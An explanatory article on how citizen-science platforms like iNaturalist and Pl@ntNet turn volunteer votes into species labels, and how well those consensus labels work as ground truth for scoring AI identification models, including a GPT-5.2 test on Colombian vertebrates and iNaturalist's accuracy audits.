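# Crowd consensus as ground truth for evaluating AI where experts are scarce

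## What does it mean to treat crowd consensus as ground truth?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each with a recorded answer. Developers run an AI system on the questions and report the share of its outputs that match the recorded answers. Many people in the field call those answers "ground truth", a term from aerial survey, where it meant going to the place in the photograph to see what was there. Most benchmark builders can't check answers by direct observation, so they need people who know the subject to write them. In many subjects, such people are few and busy. Builders instead put each question to several people from a larger group who know somewhat less, then use a fixed rule to reduce the replies to one answer.

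Volunteers who identify wild plants, animals and fungi from photographs have treated consensus as the correct answer for years, on a scale few other fields match. Their platforms keep the votes as well as the resulting labels, specialists have rechecked samples of those labels, and engineers have used the labels to train and test AI models. This makes species identification a good field in which to test how well crowd consensus serves as ground truth.

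### How labels become a score

A reference label is the answer against which a builder scores a system's output, whether or not that answer is true. A consensus label is a reference label that comes from combining several people's answers under a fixed rule. Take a test of n photographs, and write rᵢ for the reference label of photograph i and yᵢ for the system's answer. Then

accuracy = (number of photographs where yᵢ = rᵢ) ÷ n

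The formula does not include tᵢ, the organism's true species. The score measures agreement with the labels, which is the same as accuracy only if the labels are right. If five labels in a hundred are wrong, a botanist who names all hundred plants correctly scores 95, while a system that has learned the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge can score 100.

An expert's answer is also a reference label, and it can be wrong. It is usually better than crowd consensus because it rests on better evidence. A taxonomist (a biologist who classifies and names organisms) may have the dead specimen and can count scales, dissect a flower or sequence DNA. A photograph often doesn't show the one feature that separates two species, and in those cases more votes can't make up for the missing evidence.

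Species names also change. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, gives the example of *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine of the Colombian Caribbean that zoologists described as a species only in 2025, after revising a group of similar porcupines. Even the best label anyone could have given a photograph of it in 2024 is now wrong.

### Why experts are scarce

A specialist's competence tends to be limited to one family of organisms or one part of the world. Someone who can tell apart the longhorn beetles of Borneo may know little about European mosses. The expertise that exists is also poorly matched to the need. *Red List* assessments, the standard judgements of how close a species is to extinction, often take two to five years per major group of organisms, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), and they cover vertebrates and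 the Global North far better than invertebrates and the tropics. Insects have more species than any other group of animals, and Live Science's *AI is rapidly identifying new species. Can we trust the results?* points out that most of those species have yet to be identified.

Experts would struggle to check all the photographs. iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*, the home page of the largest general platform, listed more than 300 million observations of over 550,000 species in October 2026. An observation is one record, usually photographs of a single organism with a place and a date. Looking at each record for ten seconds would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 working years, and the reviewers would need to know half a million species between them. The supply of capable amateurs is also a concern. In December 2025 iNaturalist started its first "ID-a-thon", a month-long drive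 to bring in more people to identify other users' finds, and released a demo on how to scale up identification expertise.

### Two platforms

iNaturalist is a nonprofit. A user photographs a wild organism and uploads the picture, the app's image-recognition model suggests a name at once, and other users confirm or correct it. Whoever proposes a name is an identifier. Nobody has to pass a test to become one, and a professor's identification carries the same weight as a beginner's. By January 2026, iNaturalist (2026) counted over four million accounts that had added at least one verifiable observation. Once the data are complete and more than two-thirds of at least two identifications agree, usually on a species, the observation becomes Research Grade. Despite the name, no researcher need have seen it. Two amateurs are enough.

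Pl@ntNet, set up by a group of French research institutes, covers only plants. A user photographs a leaf, flower, fruit or piece of bark, then chooses from a ranked list of candidate species produced by an image-recognition model. Other users can support that choice or propose another, and Pl@ntNet gives more weight to people whose past answers suggest that they know more species. It then uses the resulting labels to train its model. *INQUIRE-Search* (2025) lists Pl@ntNet, iNaturalist and the Macaulay Library, an archive of wildlife recordings and photographs, among the platforms that now host hundreds of millions of image-based observations. Researchers have few other sources of large sets of labelled nature photographs.

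### GPT-5.2 and 10,000 Colombian vertebrates

Paez Salamanca's work in 2026 followed a problem with identifying animals in camera-trap images. Sembrandopaz, a Colombian community organisation, had set the traps in its reserves in Montes de María, a region where armed conflict had interrupted ecological research. The traps produced thousands of images and the organisation had few people who could name the animals, so it used ChatGPT for a first pass. ChatGPT suggested that one small mammal was *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama, although the prompt had specified Colombia. Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, an expert at Universidad EAFIT, identified the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, an opossum.

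An expert labelled that one photograph, but the 10,000 in the test that followed have Research Grade labels. Paez Salamanca listed the vertebrates with Research Grade photographs from Colombia, kept the three most species-rich orders in each of five groups, and drew 2,000 photographs per group. The draw gave each order an equal chance, then each genus within the order, so that a few heavily photographed species could not fill the sample. Within a genus, species whose identifications met with more agreement were more likely to be selected. Consensus therefore influenced the choice of species as well as supplying the answers, and that choice, if anything, favoured species that people easily agree on.

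The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had already been superseded when the article came out in November. It received each photograph without a file name, date or coordinates. According to the prompt, the animal "was seen in Colombia", but Paez Salamanca had drawn the photographs from iNaturalist's worldwide pool, so a photograph of a bird on the Colombian list might have been taken in Canada. GPT-5.2 had to return a family, genus, species and confidence level for every photograph. An answer counted as correct at species level only if both parts of the Latin name matched the label, after a check for synonyms and spelling differences against the Catalogue of Life, a reference list of accepted names.

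GPT-5.2 matched the label on 948 photographs, or 9.5%.

| Group | Eligible species | Species sampled | Photographs | Species matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 547 | 294 | 2,000 | 53 | 2.6% |
| Birds | 1,260 | 663 | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |
| Fishes | 290 | 273 | 2,000 | 81 | 4.0% |
| Mammals | 143 | 140 | 2,000 | 345 | 17.2% |
| Reptiles | 531 | 320 | 2,000 | 379 | 18.9% |
| All | 2,771 | 1,690 | 10,000 | 948 | 9.5% |

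The model marked few answers as high confidence (154, of which 109 were for mammals). Its matches were more frequent for species with more Research Grade photographs online. This held in every group except amphibians, where the data were inconclusive. Claude and Gemini models, given the same photographs and prompt, showed broadly the same tendency.

Paez Salamanca also fitted curves of accuracy against the number of photographs. Their upward trend is believable, but the accuracy levels they give are not. Paez Salamanca reads off 41% for mammals near the data-poor end, which should be below the mammal average because the curves rise with the number of photographs, yet the raw average is 17.2%. The curves give confident answers extra weight, but even if every high-confidence answer were right, that would raise the average only to about 23%.

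### What the 9.5% measures

Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, a post on the publisher's blog, reports that GPT-5.2 "correctly identified" 9.5% of the images. The study's own wording, that 948 identifications matched the reference species, is more exact, but the difference matters little here because GPT-5.2's accuracy would be low even if many labels were wrong. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* put the error of such labels at about 5% in 2024. That estimate covers Research Grade observations in general, and the error may well be higher in a sample that favours obscure genera. But even if one label in five were wrong and GPT-5.2 had named the true species in each of those cases, its real accuracy would still be under 30%.

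The design of the test matters far more. The sample gives a rarely photographed frog genus the same chance of being selected as a common one in the same order, so the 9.5% figure does not predict how often GPT-5.2 would be right about the next animal someone photographs in Colombia. It also does not show how the model would do if it could decline to answer. A sensible herpetologist would label a small brown frog "*Pristimantis*, species unclear" and move on, and iNaturalist tells its identifiers to go no further than the evidence allows and to skip what they are unsure of. The model, unlike the people who made the labels, could not abstain. Paez Salamanca accepts this and describes the set-up as a stress test of forced answers.

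Counting only exact matches also hides how wrong the other answers were. In the typical mammal family, 31.2% of the wrong answers were still in the right family. For fishes the figure was 1.8%, and in the typical fish family 18.8% of the wrong answers were not fishes. That is a strange mistake for a model of this generation. The photographs may be poor, the model may be worse at fish than expected, or some photographs may have the wrong labels. A specialist could probably tell which from a few hundred of the images, but access to the list of records is controlled, and no expert re-labelled a sample for the study.

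Scores measured against crowd labels can also be very high. *From pixels to conservation* reports that a specialist model reached 96.6% accuracy across 48 species on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of camera-trap pictures from Tanzania labelled by volunteers. That matched the volunteers' own accuracy. The model chose from those 48 species and had trained on pictures from the same cameras. Later models of this kind did worse on rare species, and their accuracy fell to 60–70% on other African ecosystems. Readers can't learn much about a system from either 96.6% or 9.5% without knowing which photographs the builder chose and what answers the system could give.

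### How iNaturalist tests its own model

The reference label begins to matter when a model scores high, as iNaturalist's vision model does. That model is trained on volunteers' photographs and identifications. *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026), a post on iNaturalist's blog, announced version 2.27 on 7 January. This version covers 112,613 taxa (named groups of organisms, such as species, genera or families). To compare it with version 2.26, iNaturalist measured accuracy on random Research Grade observations that had been left out of training, using 1,000 from each of several large groups. iNaturalist updates the model every month or two and had released a newer version by July (iNaturalist, 2026).

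*Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, an iNaturalist staff post from March 2024, explains that the team scores the model as correct in this test if the species it ranks first matches the species the community settled on, and incorrect if it doesn't. iNaturalist has also said on its forum that it compares the model's answer to the name on the observation, "not to any 'expert' standard".

This is a reasonable choice for the team's main purpose, which is to decide whether this month's model is fit to replace last month's. If both models are scored against the same labels, much of the label error affects them alike. In an experiment described in the 2024 post, the team trained two models on different selections of photographs for the same taxa. Their scores differed by less than two percentage points, so the team is suspicious of gains smaller than that. The test also exposed a weakness in the models,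 which do better in North America and Europe, where most of the photographs come from, than in South America or Africa.

The test is a poorer guide to how often the model identifies species correctly. Its photographs are new to the model, but their labels come from the same community that labeled the training data. If identifiers regularly mistake one fly for its lookalike, the model will learn the same error and the test will mark it correct. The test also leaves out the hardest photographs, because observations on which identifiers never agreed do not become Research Grade. And some species are missing from the model's vocabulary, which includes a taxon only once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations. In December 2025, iNaturalist's blog described *Pleurothallis maitamae*, an orchid that grows in a single patch of high Colombian moorland. A student uploaded a photograph of it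 in 2019, and at least seven other users had recorded it too, but no one suggested that the species was new to science until an orchid specialist came across the picture. Before that, the observers could have agreed on an existing species name, but any such name would have been wrong.

iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reported that version 2.16 averaged 90.7% on this test in late 2024. An estimated 5% of Research Grade labels are wrong, so a model that never made a mistake would score about 95%. Wrong labels could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 90.7% and 100%. But the model could also share many of the crowd's errors, and then 90.7% would overstate its accuracy. The score alone can't show which is the case. The same error rate made no difference to the verdict on GPT-5.2, but it is enough to leave the verdict on a good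 model open. AI systems in many fields are now good, so evaluators need to know when a crowd's agreement is reliable enough to stand in for the truth.

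## How do platforms turn many votes into one label?

Four people may identify the insect in the same iNaturalist photograph as a beetle, a ladybird, a three-banded ladybird and a seven-spotted ladybird. The last two answers contradict each other, while the first two are only less specific. A platform needs a rule for turning these answers into one name, or into no name when the answers are inconclusive. iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet use very different rules, so the same votes can produce different labels.

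### iNaturalist: equal votes on a tree

Species sit inside genera, genera inside families, and so on up to all living things. A vote for the seven-spotted ladybird is therefore also a vote for its genus, for the ladybird family, for beetles and for insects. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* sets out how the platform uses this. For each taxon that somebody has named, and each larger group that contains one, it computes

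score = agreements ÷ (agreements + disagreements + ancestor disagreements)

iNaturalist's consensus label, the Community Taxon, is the finest taxon with at least two agreements and a score above 2/3. An agreement is a vote for the taxon or anything inside it, and a disagreement is a vote for something on another branch of the tree. An ancestor disagreement is a vote for a larger group by someone who explicitly rejects the finer name.

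On iNaturalist, every vote counts equally, including an expert's. This principle goes back at least to January 2014, when users discussed it in a mailing-list thread, *community identifications*. One user, Mikael Behrens, liked it because it "puts more faith in the iNaturalist community which I think deserves it." Under iNaturalist's *How to use the Identify Page*, users should agree with a name only if they can verify it independently, but votes that simply copy the name count just as much.

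iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?* follows the votes on a real ladybird. The observer, adrianne4, called it an insect, and a second user, bbunny, narrowed that to the ladybird family. Then adrianne4 switched to the three-banded ladybird, and silversea_starsong named the seven-spotted ladybird instead. Each species now had one vote for it and one against, a score of 1/2. All three people agreed on the family, so the label moved up to the family. Two more users then chose the seven-spotted ladybird, which brought its score to 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The label moved down to that species and the observation became Research Grade. The vote for the family counted neither for nor against the species, because it fits both of them.

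### Two wrong votes need five right ones

Suppose that w people have voted for the wrong species and r people for the right one. The right species wins when

r ÷ (r + w) > 2/3, which is the same as r > 2w

Three right votes are enough to overcome one wrong vote. Overcoming two wrong votes takes five right ones, because four would give a score of exactly 2/3 and the score has to be higher than that. If the two species belong to the same genus and nobody changes a vote, the label changes as follows.

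| Wrong votes | Right votes | Score of wrong species | Score of right species | Consensus label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | – | Wrong species |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Genus |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Genus |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Genus |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Genus |
| 2 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Right species |

So a weakly supported name is easier to remove than to replace. One objection is enough to remove a name with two votes. This is deliberate. iNaturalist writes that the algorithm "slightly favors dissent, because we've found that dissenters are often correct". But to establish the right name, four more people who know it must then find the same photograph, and the platform may not have four such people for an obscure fly. Until then, the label is correct but coarse, and the observation normally loses its Research Grade status.

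Persuading mistaken identifiers takes fewer votes than outvoting them. According to iNaturalist's *What if I disagree with someone's identification?*, anyone can change or withdraw their vote, and the platform encourages people to explain their reasons in a comment. If one of the two mistaken identifiers withdraws, three right votes are enough, and if both do, two are enough. This only works if people come back to look at old votes, and many don't. In a forum thread from around the end of 2025, *Blog Post Discussion*, a user pointed to a project that had gathered more than half a million observations stuck at two votes against one. That is a small fraction of 300 million observations, but these are the kind of cases where a correct label would be informative.

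### Vague votes and objections

A person who writes "ladybird family" under somebody else's "seven-spotted ladybird" may not know the species, or may think that the species is wrong, so iNaturalist asks which they mean. The vote affects the species score only if the person explicitly objects to the species, which they can do without knowing the right name. If two people have named the species and a third objects at family level, the species scores 2 ÷ (2 + 0 + 1), or exactly 2/3, and the label moves back up to a larger group.

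A flaw in how iNaturalist counts these objections makes some labels coarser than voters intended. Someone who objects at family level usually means only that the species is wrong, but iNaturalist also counts the objection against everything between the family and that species, including the genus. *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements*, an iNaturalist staff post from June 2019, gives an example in which the label is "lady beetles" under the platform's reading and "Asian lady beetle" under the reading most users have in mind. Staff promised in the post to offer a choice between the two readings, but later commented under it that they had made no change and had no plans to make one.

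Each observation also has another label, the Observation Taxon, which appears at the top of the page. One vote can set it. In an example from iNaturalist's *explicit disagreement update*, one person votes for *Homo sapiens* and another for the genus *Homo* without objecting to the species. The Community Taxon is *Homo* because both people agree on it, but the Observation Taxon is *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who builds a test from the platform's data without the Research Grade filter can easily mistake one person's opinion for a consensus.

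Even with the filter, Research Grade labels are not all of one kind:

- An observation can qualify at any level below family if the community votes that nobody can improve the identification, as iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* explains. Some of the labels are therefore genera.
- Observers can reject the consensus on their own observations, which then become Research Grade only if the community comes round to the observer's name. A photographer can hold back a label in this way, and no specialist can.
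- Since 2 October 2025 the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon have had to match. Before that, an observation could qualify with a consensus on the species and a single vote for a subspecies. In the forum thread *Needs ID at subspecies*, a staff member explained that the change reaches an older observation only when somebody edits or votes on it.

Votes keep coming in and species names keep changing, so the same photograph may have a different label next month. In *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues advise researchers to record the date they download the data.

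### Pl@ntNet: weighted votes

Pl@ntNet does not treat its users as equals. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, describe how it estimates each person's knowledge from the votes themselves, without asking for qualifications. The difficulty is circular. To know who is reliable, Pl@ntNet needs correct labels, and to get correct labels, it needs to know who is reliable. It starts from a rough guess and improves both in turn:

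1. Give every user a weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, add up the weights behind each proposed species. The species with the largest total becomes the label.
3. Mark the label as valid if the weight behind it is at least 2 and makes up at least 70% of all the weight cast on that observation.
4. For each user, count the different species on which the user's vote matches the current label. A species from the user's own observations counts as one, provided that the label is valid. A species that the user has named only on other people's observations counts as a tenth. Round the sum to a whole number, n.
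5. Give the user a new weight, w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74, and go back to step 2. Stop when the results settle.

The square root makes the weight grow more slowly as the number of species rises, so a user with 400 species counts for less than four times as much as one with 100. The n^0.2 term keeps the weight low for users with few species, which separates people trying out the app from people who stay.

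| Species identified (n) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 5.63 |
| 100 | 8.23 |

Two newcomers who agree have a combined weight of 1.48, which is too low to make a label valid, but three have 2.23, which is enough. A user's weight passes 2 at eight species, and from then on their vote alone makes a label valid unless someone with enough weight disagrees. Lefort and colleagues call such users self-validating. Someone who only votes on other people's photographs needs close to eighty species to become self-validating, because a person standing in front of the plant can see more than a photograph shows.

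Pl@ntNet's team chose these constants by judgement, to fit what it already believed about its users. Slides from a talk at the Collège de France (2024) list a weight of 0.3 for a new user and 1.2 for a user with five species. These weights fit the same formula with 0.3 in place of 0.74. If the threshold was also 2 then, a label needed votes from seven new users rather than three to become valid, and a user needed eleven species rather than eight to become self-validating.

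Pl@ntNet trains its image-recognition model only on valid observations whose images also have enough votes on their quality. It still uses the weighting, which Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* as part of a platform that now has 9 million registered users and 30 million shared observations. Lefort and colleagues also tried counting the recognition model's prediction as a vote, but the algorithm above uses only people's votes.

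### What the weight leaves out

Lefort and colleagues rate users by how many species they identify, which favors botanists. They rejected rating users by how often they agree with everyone else because that would give botanists less weight than ordinary users. A botanist who works on difficult sedges and corrects other people's mistakes will often be in the minority, while someone who photographs only dandelions will almost always agree with the majority.

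But mistakes don't directly lower a user's weight, because n counts only the species that the user has named correctly at least once. A careless user who has made a thousand mistakes gets the same weight as a careful one if both have named the same number of species correctly.

A user's weight can also grow without any check from other people. Once a user reaches eight species with the help of others' votes, any photograph they upload and name immediately gets a valid label if nobody else votes on it. The label is the user's own vote, so the two agree and the species is added to the user's count. If the user then uploaded 92 photographs under 92 more species names and nobody else voted on them, the count would reach 100 and the weight 8.23. The published algorithm doesn't prevent this. Other experienced users can vote against the names, but most observations never get a second vote.

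Each user also has only one weight for all plants. A user who has identified 100 orchids votes on grasses with a weight of 8.23, while a grass specialist with a new account has a weight of 0.74.

### Why Pl@ntNet can't use Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more precise way to describe what each person knows, as part of a method for combining doctors' answers about patients. The method is now a standard one for crowdsourced labels. It describes each judge with a table, called a confusion matrix, that has a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the judge might give. If a doctor records "moderate" for three in ten severe cases, the entry in the "severe" row and "moderate" column is 0.3.

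With these tables, the probability that the true answer is c, given the votes, is proportional to

(how common c is) × (the probability that judge 1 would answer as they did if c were true) × (the same for judge 2) × …

Nobody knows the tables in advance, so the method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote. It counts how often each judge confused one answer with another, uses those counts to recalculate the probable labels, and repeats both steps. Pl@ntNet's algorithm alternates in the same way. The multiplication assumes that, for a given true answer, judges make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and a simplification of reality.

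This kind of detail would be very useful for plants, because a table could show that one user reliably tells oaks apart but mixes up two common buttercups. The method would then give more weight to that user's oak identifications than to their buttercup ones. If the user consistently mistook one buttercup for the other, the method could even use the wrong answer as evidence for the right one.

The trouble is the size of the tables. With K possible answers, each judge has K(K − 1) free probabilities. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine ratings from several AI judges, uses Dawid and Skene's method as a point of comparison. On a five-point scale that means 20 numbers per judge, which a few hundred ratings can pin down reasonably well. The Pl@ntNet data that Lefort and colleagues studied have 11,425 species and 823,251 users:

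11,425² × 823,251 ≈ 10¹⁴ numbers to estimate

The users had cast about nine million votes, so the general method would have to estimate roughly twelve million unknown numbers per vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the method needs about as many answers as parameters, or more. In addition, 310,564 of the users had voted exactly once, and no statistical technique can fill in a table of 130 million cells from one vote. Most of the cells would be close to zero, since hardly anyone mistakes an oak for an orchid, but the general method has to estimate them all. Pl@ntNet has since grown to 85,000 species, which would make the table even larger.

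*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes two simpler versions. One replaces the table with a single accuracy figure for each person, and the other sorts people into groups with similar tables. The single figure is easy to estimate but, like Pl@ntNet's weight, doesn't show which species a person confuses.

### One dispute under both rules

Suppose three newcomers look at a photograph of a white-flowered plant and call it wild carrot. A fourth user, who has identified 100 species, calls it hemlock.

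If three of four iNaturalist users identify a plant as wild carrot, that label scores 0.75 and becomes the consensus. The observation is then Research Grade if it meets the other data requirements. Seven people in all would have to vote for hemlock to change the label to hemlock.

On Pl@ntNet, the newcomers have a combined weight of 2.23 and the experienced user has 8.23, so hemlock wins with 79% of the total weight. The label meets both thresholds, so it is valid and the photograph can go into the training data as hemlock. If five newcomers had voted for wild carrot, hemlock's share would have dropped below 70% and the label would not have been valid. Twelve newcomers would have changed the label to wild carrot, and 26 would have made that label valid.

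Trusting the experienced user is usually right here, but the accuracy of Pl@ntNet's label depends on how well it estimates what each user knows. If the experienced user's 100 species are all orchids and the newcomers are botany students who spent the morning studying the carrot family, iNaturalist's rule gives the better label.

### The comparison on 26,811 observations

Lefort and colleagues compared several rules on plants from south-western Europe, using votes that Pl@ntNet's users had cast between 2017 and October 2023. They identified 98 experts by asking known botanists to name others and adding users with confirmed botanical experience from Tela Botanica, a network of French-speaking botanists. The test included every observation on which at least one expert had voted, and used the expert's answer as the reference label. After the team dropped four observations on which experts contradicted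 each other, 26,811 remained.

| Rule | How it works | Matches with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | One vote each, most votes wins | 97% |
| Agreement weighting | Votes weighted by how often the user agrees with the majority | 98% |
| Two-thirds | At least two votes, at least two-thirds in agreement | 60% |
| Pl@ntNet | Votes weighted by number of species identified | 99% |

The rule most like iNaturalist's scores very poorly on these figures, mostly because the team counted it as a wrong answer when a rule gave no valid label. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues justify this in an earlier conference paper, *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm using label aggregation*, on the grounds that an expert had been able to decide. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to collect as many training photographs as possible, but it does not show how often a rule gives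 a wrong name.

Only 17,125 of the observations, or 64%, had more than one vote. (The paper describes this group both as having "more than two" votes and as having at least two, but only "at least two" fits the 60% result.) The two-thirds rule can't label an observation with a single vote, so it could have scored at most 64%. It matched the expert on about 94% of the observations with more than one vote, and some of the other 6% were split votes that it left unlabeled.

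The high scores have a different problem, because the experts' own votes seem to have gone into the calculation. The paper doesn't say so, but its numbers are hard to explain otherwise. Every observation in the test has an expert's vote, so where there is only one vote, it must be the expert's. Without the experts' votes, 36% of the observations would have had no votes, and the majority rule could not have scored 97%.

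This makes the test very easy. On 9,686 observations the expert was the only voter, so the majority label was the expert's own. On another 15,862 several people voted and all agreed, so the majority label again matched the expert's. Together these make up 95% of the test, so the majority rule was bound to score at least 95%, and it scored 97%.

Voters disagreed on only 1,263 observations, which are the ones that show how the rules differ. On these, Pl@ntNet's rule recovered almost 90% of the species that the experts had named, compared with 73% for agreement weighting, 71% for the majority and 41% for the two-thirds rule. Recovering more species, rather than just more photographs, matters for training because a model can't learn a species that has dropped out of its data. Pl@ntNet's rule also had the highest precision, which is the share of a rule's labels for a species that are right, averaged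 over species. The two-thirds rule gave fewer names than the majority and agreement weighting, but its precision was higher than theirs.

Even in this group, Pl@ntNet counted the expert's vote along with the others. It gives a lot of weight to people who have identified many species, as recognised botanists usually have. When a botanist disagrees with a casual user, Pl@ntNet's rule therefore tends to side with the botanist, and the test marks the resulting label correct. The test shows that the weights pick out experts, which is impressive because the algorithm had no list of them. But it provides much less evidence about whether the labels are correct on the millions of photographs that no expert has looked at.

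The two-thirds rule in the comparison is also not quite the one iNaturalist uses. The conference paper calls it "iNaturalist", while the later paper calls it "TwoThird" and describes it as part of iNaturalist's system. The rule accepts a vote of two to one, which iNaturalist does not. It also has no taxonomic tree, so a split between two buttercup species produces no label, whereas iNaturalist would record the genus. The team applied the rule to votes from Pl@ntNet, where users cast only about 1.3 votes per observation. One experienced user can settle a label there, so a second vote is often unnecessary, but an observation on iNaturalist can't become Research Grade without one. This helps explain why the rule, which needs two votes, kept only 23% of Pl@ntNet's observations.

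A fairer test would hide the experts' votes and see how often the remaining users reach the same answer. In November 2025 Lefort, Affouard and colleagues publicly released the data needed for this in *Pl@ntNet-CrowdSWE-v2*, a revised set of votes that excludes observations with several images. It covers 5.6 million observations, 21,656 of which have an expert's answer. The test would have to leave out observations on which the expert was the only voter, but well over ten thousand would remain if the proportions are similar to those in the first version.

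## How often is the consensus label right?

Measuring how often a consensus label is right requires identifying the same photographs again. iNaturalist has organised this several times. In 2017 it invited experts to identify photographs without seeing the existing names. Since 2024 it has sent random samples of observations to its own identifiers, who can see what earlier identifiers wrote. About 85% of Research Grade labels were correct by the first method, and usually about 95% by the second. Much of that gap comes from how the tests worked, so neither figure means much without knowing how its test was designed.

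### Blind experts in 2017

In April 2017, iNaturalist's *identification quality experiment update* gave results for the first 1,156 expert identifications. The experts saw the photographs but not other people's identifications or comments. iNaturalist compared each expert's answer with the name the observation had just before the expert identified it. In 88% of cases, the expert gave the same name or a more specific one within it. In 8%, the expert gave a name on a different branch of the taxonomic tree, such as a different salamander. In the other 4%, the expert gave a broader name, for example the genus *Taricha* where the observation had the species *Taricha torosa*, and iNaturalist counted the existing name as too precise.

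iNaturalist's *identification quality experiment update* of the following month put the share of correct names at 92%, on about 3,000 identifications. New answers can't explain the rise. The share was still 88% at 2,552 identifications, and even if every later answer had matched, it would only have reached 90% at 3,000. More likely, iNaturalist had stopped counting the "too precise" names as errors, since 88 and 4 make 92.

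Both figures cover observations in general. In 2019 an iNaturalist staff member reanalyzed only the observations on which the community had agreed on a species. About 85% of those names were accurate, ranging from 91% for birds to 65% for insects.

These numbers are probably too low. Observers often use the comments to say which of several plants in a picture they mean, and the experts couldn't read them. One expert identified a laurel sumac in a photograph meant to show a California brittlebush. Experts who could identify only the genus also counted as disagreeing with the species label, even if they thought someone else could identify the species. A participant called charlie reported two or three mistakes in every fifty blind identifications, far more than usual, and considered giving up because the wrong names were annoying other users.

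### The audits since 2024

In January 2024 iNaturalist replaced the invited experts with validators, people it asks to re-identify a sample so that it can estimate the accuracy of the existing labels. iNaturalist set out the procedure before the first round, v0.1:

1. Draw a random sample from the whole database.
2. For each observation, find up to five people who have made at least three "improving" identifications of its taxon. An identification is improving if it was the first to propose a taxon that the community later agreed with.
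3. Ask them to add the finest name they can, even if the observation is already Research Grade.
4. Compare their names with the one the observation had when iNaturalist drew the sample.

A label is correct if the validators give the same name or a more specific one within it. It is incorrect if they give a name on another branch of the taxonomy, or if they give a broader name and explicitly reject the label. It is uncertain if they give a broader name without rejecting the label, if they contradict each other, or if no qualified validator replies.

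For v0.1, iNaturalist contacted 1,232 people, and 887 took part. They reviewed 96% of the 1,000 observations, averaging four validators each. Many had received species from parts of the world they didn't know, so for v0.2 iNaturalist looked for validators with experience of the taxon on the same continent. iNaturalist (2024) then raised the sample to 10,000 for v0.3, in which more than 2,750 validators took part. For v0.4, iNaturalist narrowed the match to the same country and searched more widely when that found nobody (*Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway*, 2024). iNaturalist published v0.5 in December 2025 on the blog where loarie, the staff member who posted the earlier results, also announces new vision models. The percentages below are for the Research Grade part of each sample.

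| Round | Observations sampled | Validator's experience | Correct | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1, January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% | 3% uncertain, 2% incorrect |
| v0.2, February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% | 3% uncertain, 1% or less incorrect |
| v0.3, March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% | 5% in all |
| v0.4, May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country | 95% | 5% in all |
| v0.5, December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% | 8% uncertain, 1% incorrect |

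iNaturalist drew another 10,000 observations for v0.6 in early 2026.

Validators rejected some labels for reasons other than plain misidentification. In v0.1, iNaturalist reviewed all 13 incorrect labels among the 534 Research Grade observations. Eight had a name on the wrong branch of the taxonomic tree. Three had a species name where the photograph couldn't rule out the alternatives. The other two were on observations that combined photographs of different organisms, so no single name could have been right. iNaturalist estimated that about 350,000 observations combined photographs in this way and gave users a way to flag them.

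### Accuracy and precision

If every identifier stopped at "insect", the labels on insect photographs would be almost perfectly accurate and close to useless. iNaturalist therefore reports a second figure, which it calls precision. Unlike the precision in the Pl@ntNet comparison, it measures how fine a name is:

precision = 1 ÷ (number of species within the named taxon)

A species scores 100%, a genus of four species scores 25%, and "beetles" scores almost nothing.

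Research Grade labels in v0.1 had an average precision of 99%, as expected, since the status usually requires a species name. When iNaturalist added observations that still needed identification, accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and precision from 99% to 75%. So filtering for Research Grade removes vague names more than wrong ones. A vague label may still be good enough to test whether a system has the right family.

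### The range behind the headline

iNaturalist's headline figure counts every uncertain label as if it were wrong. If they were all right, accuracy would be higher by the whole uncertain share, so each round really gives a range:

lowest accuracy = correct ÷ all labels

highest accuracy = (correct + uncertain) ÷ all labels

The range is 95% to 98% for v0.1 and 91% to 99% for v0.5. The lower bound fell because more labels went unconfirmed in v0.5, when iNaturalist contacted about 1,000 fewer people than in earlier rounds. The drop doesn't indicate that the labels got worse, since validators rejected a smaller share of them than in v0.1. Missing replies can lower the bound much further. When validators had covered 680 of the 1,000 observations in v0.1, the range for the whole sample was 59.8% to 98.1%.

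The 5% left over in the 2024 rounds is not an error rate. In v0.1, validators rejected only 2% of Research Grade labels. A vision model that never made a mistake would therefore match between 95% and 98% of such labels, and a model that scores 90% has slightly more room for real improvement than if the ceiling were 95%.

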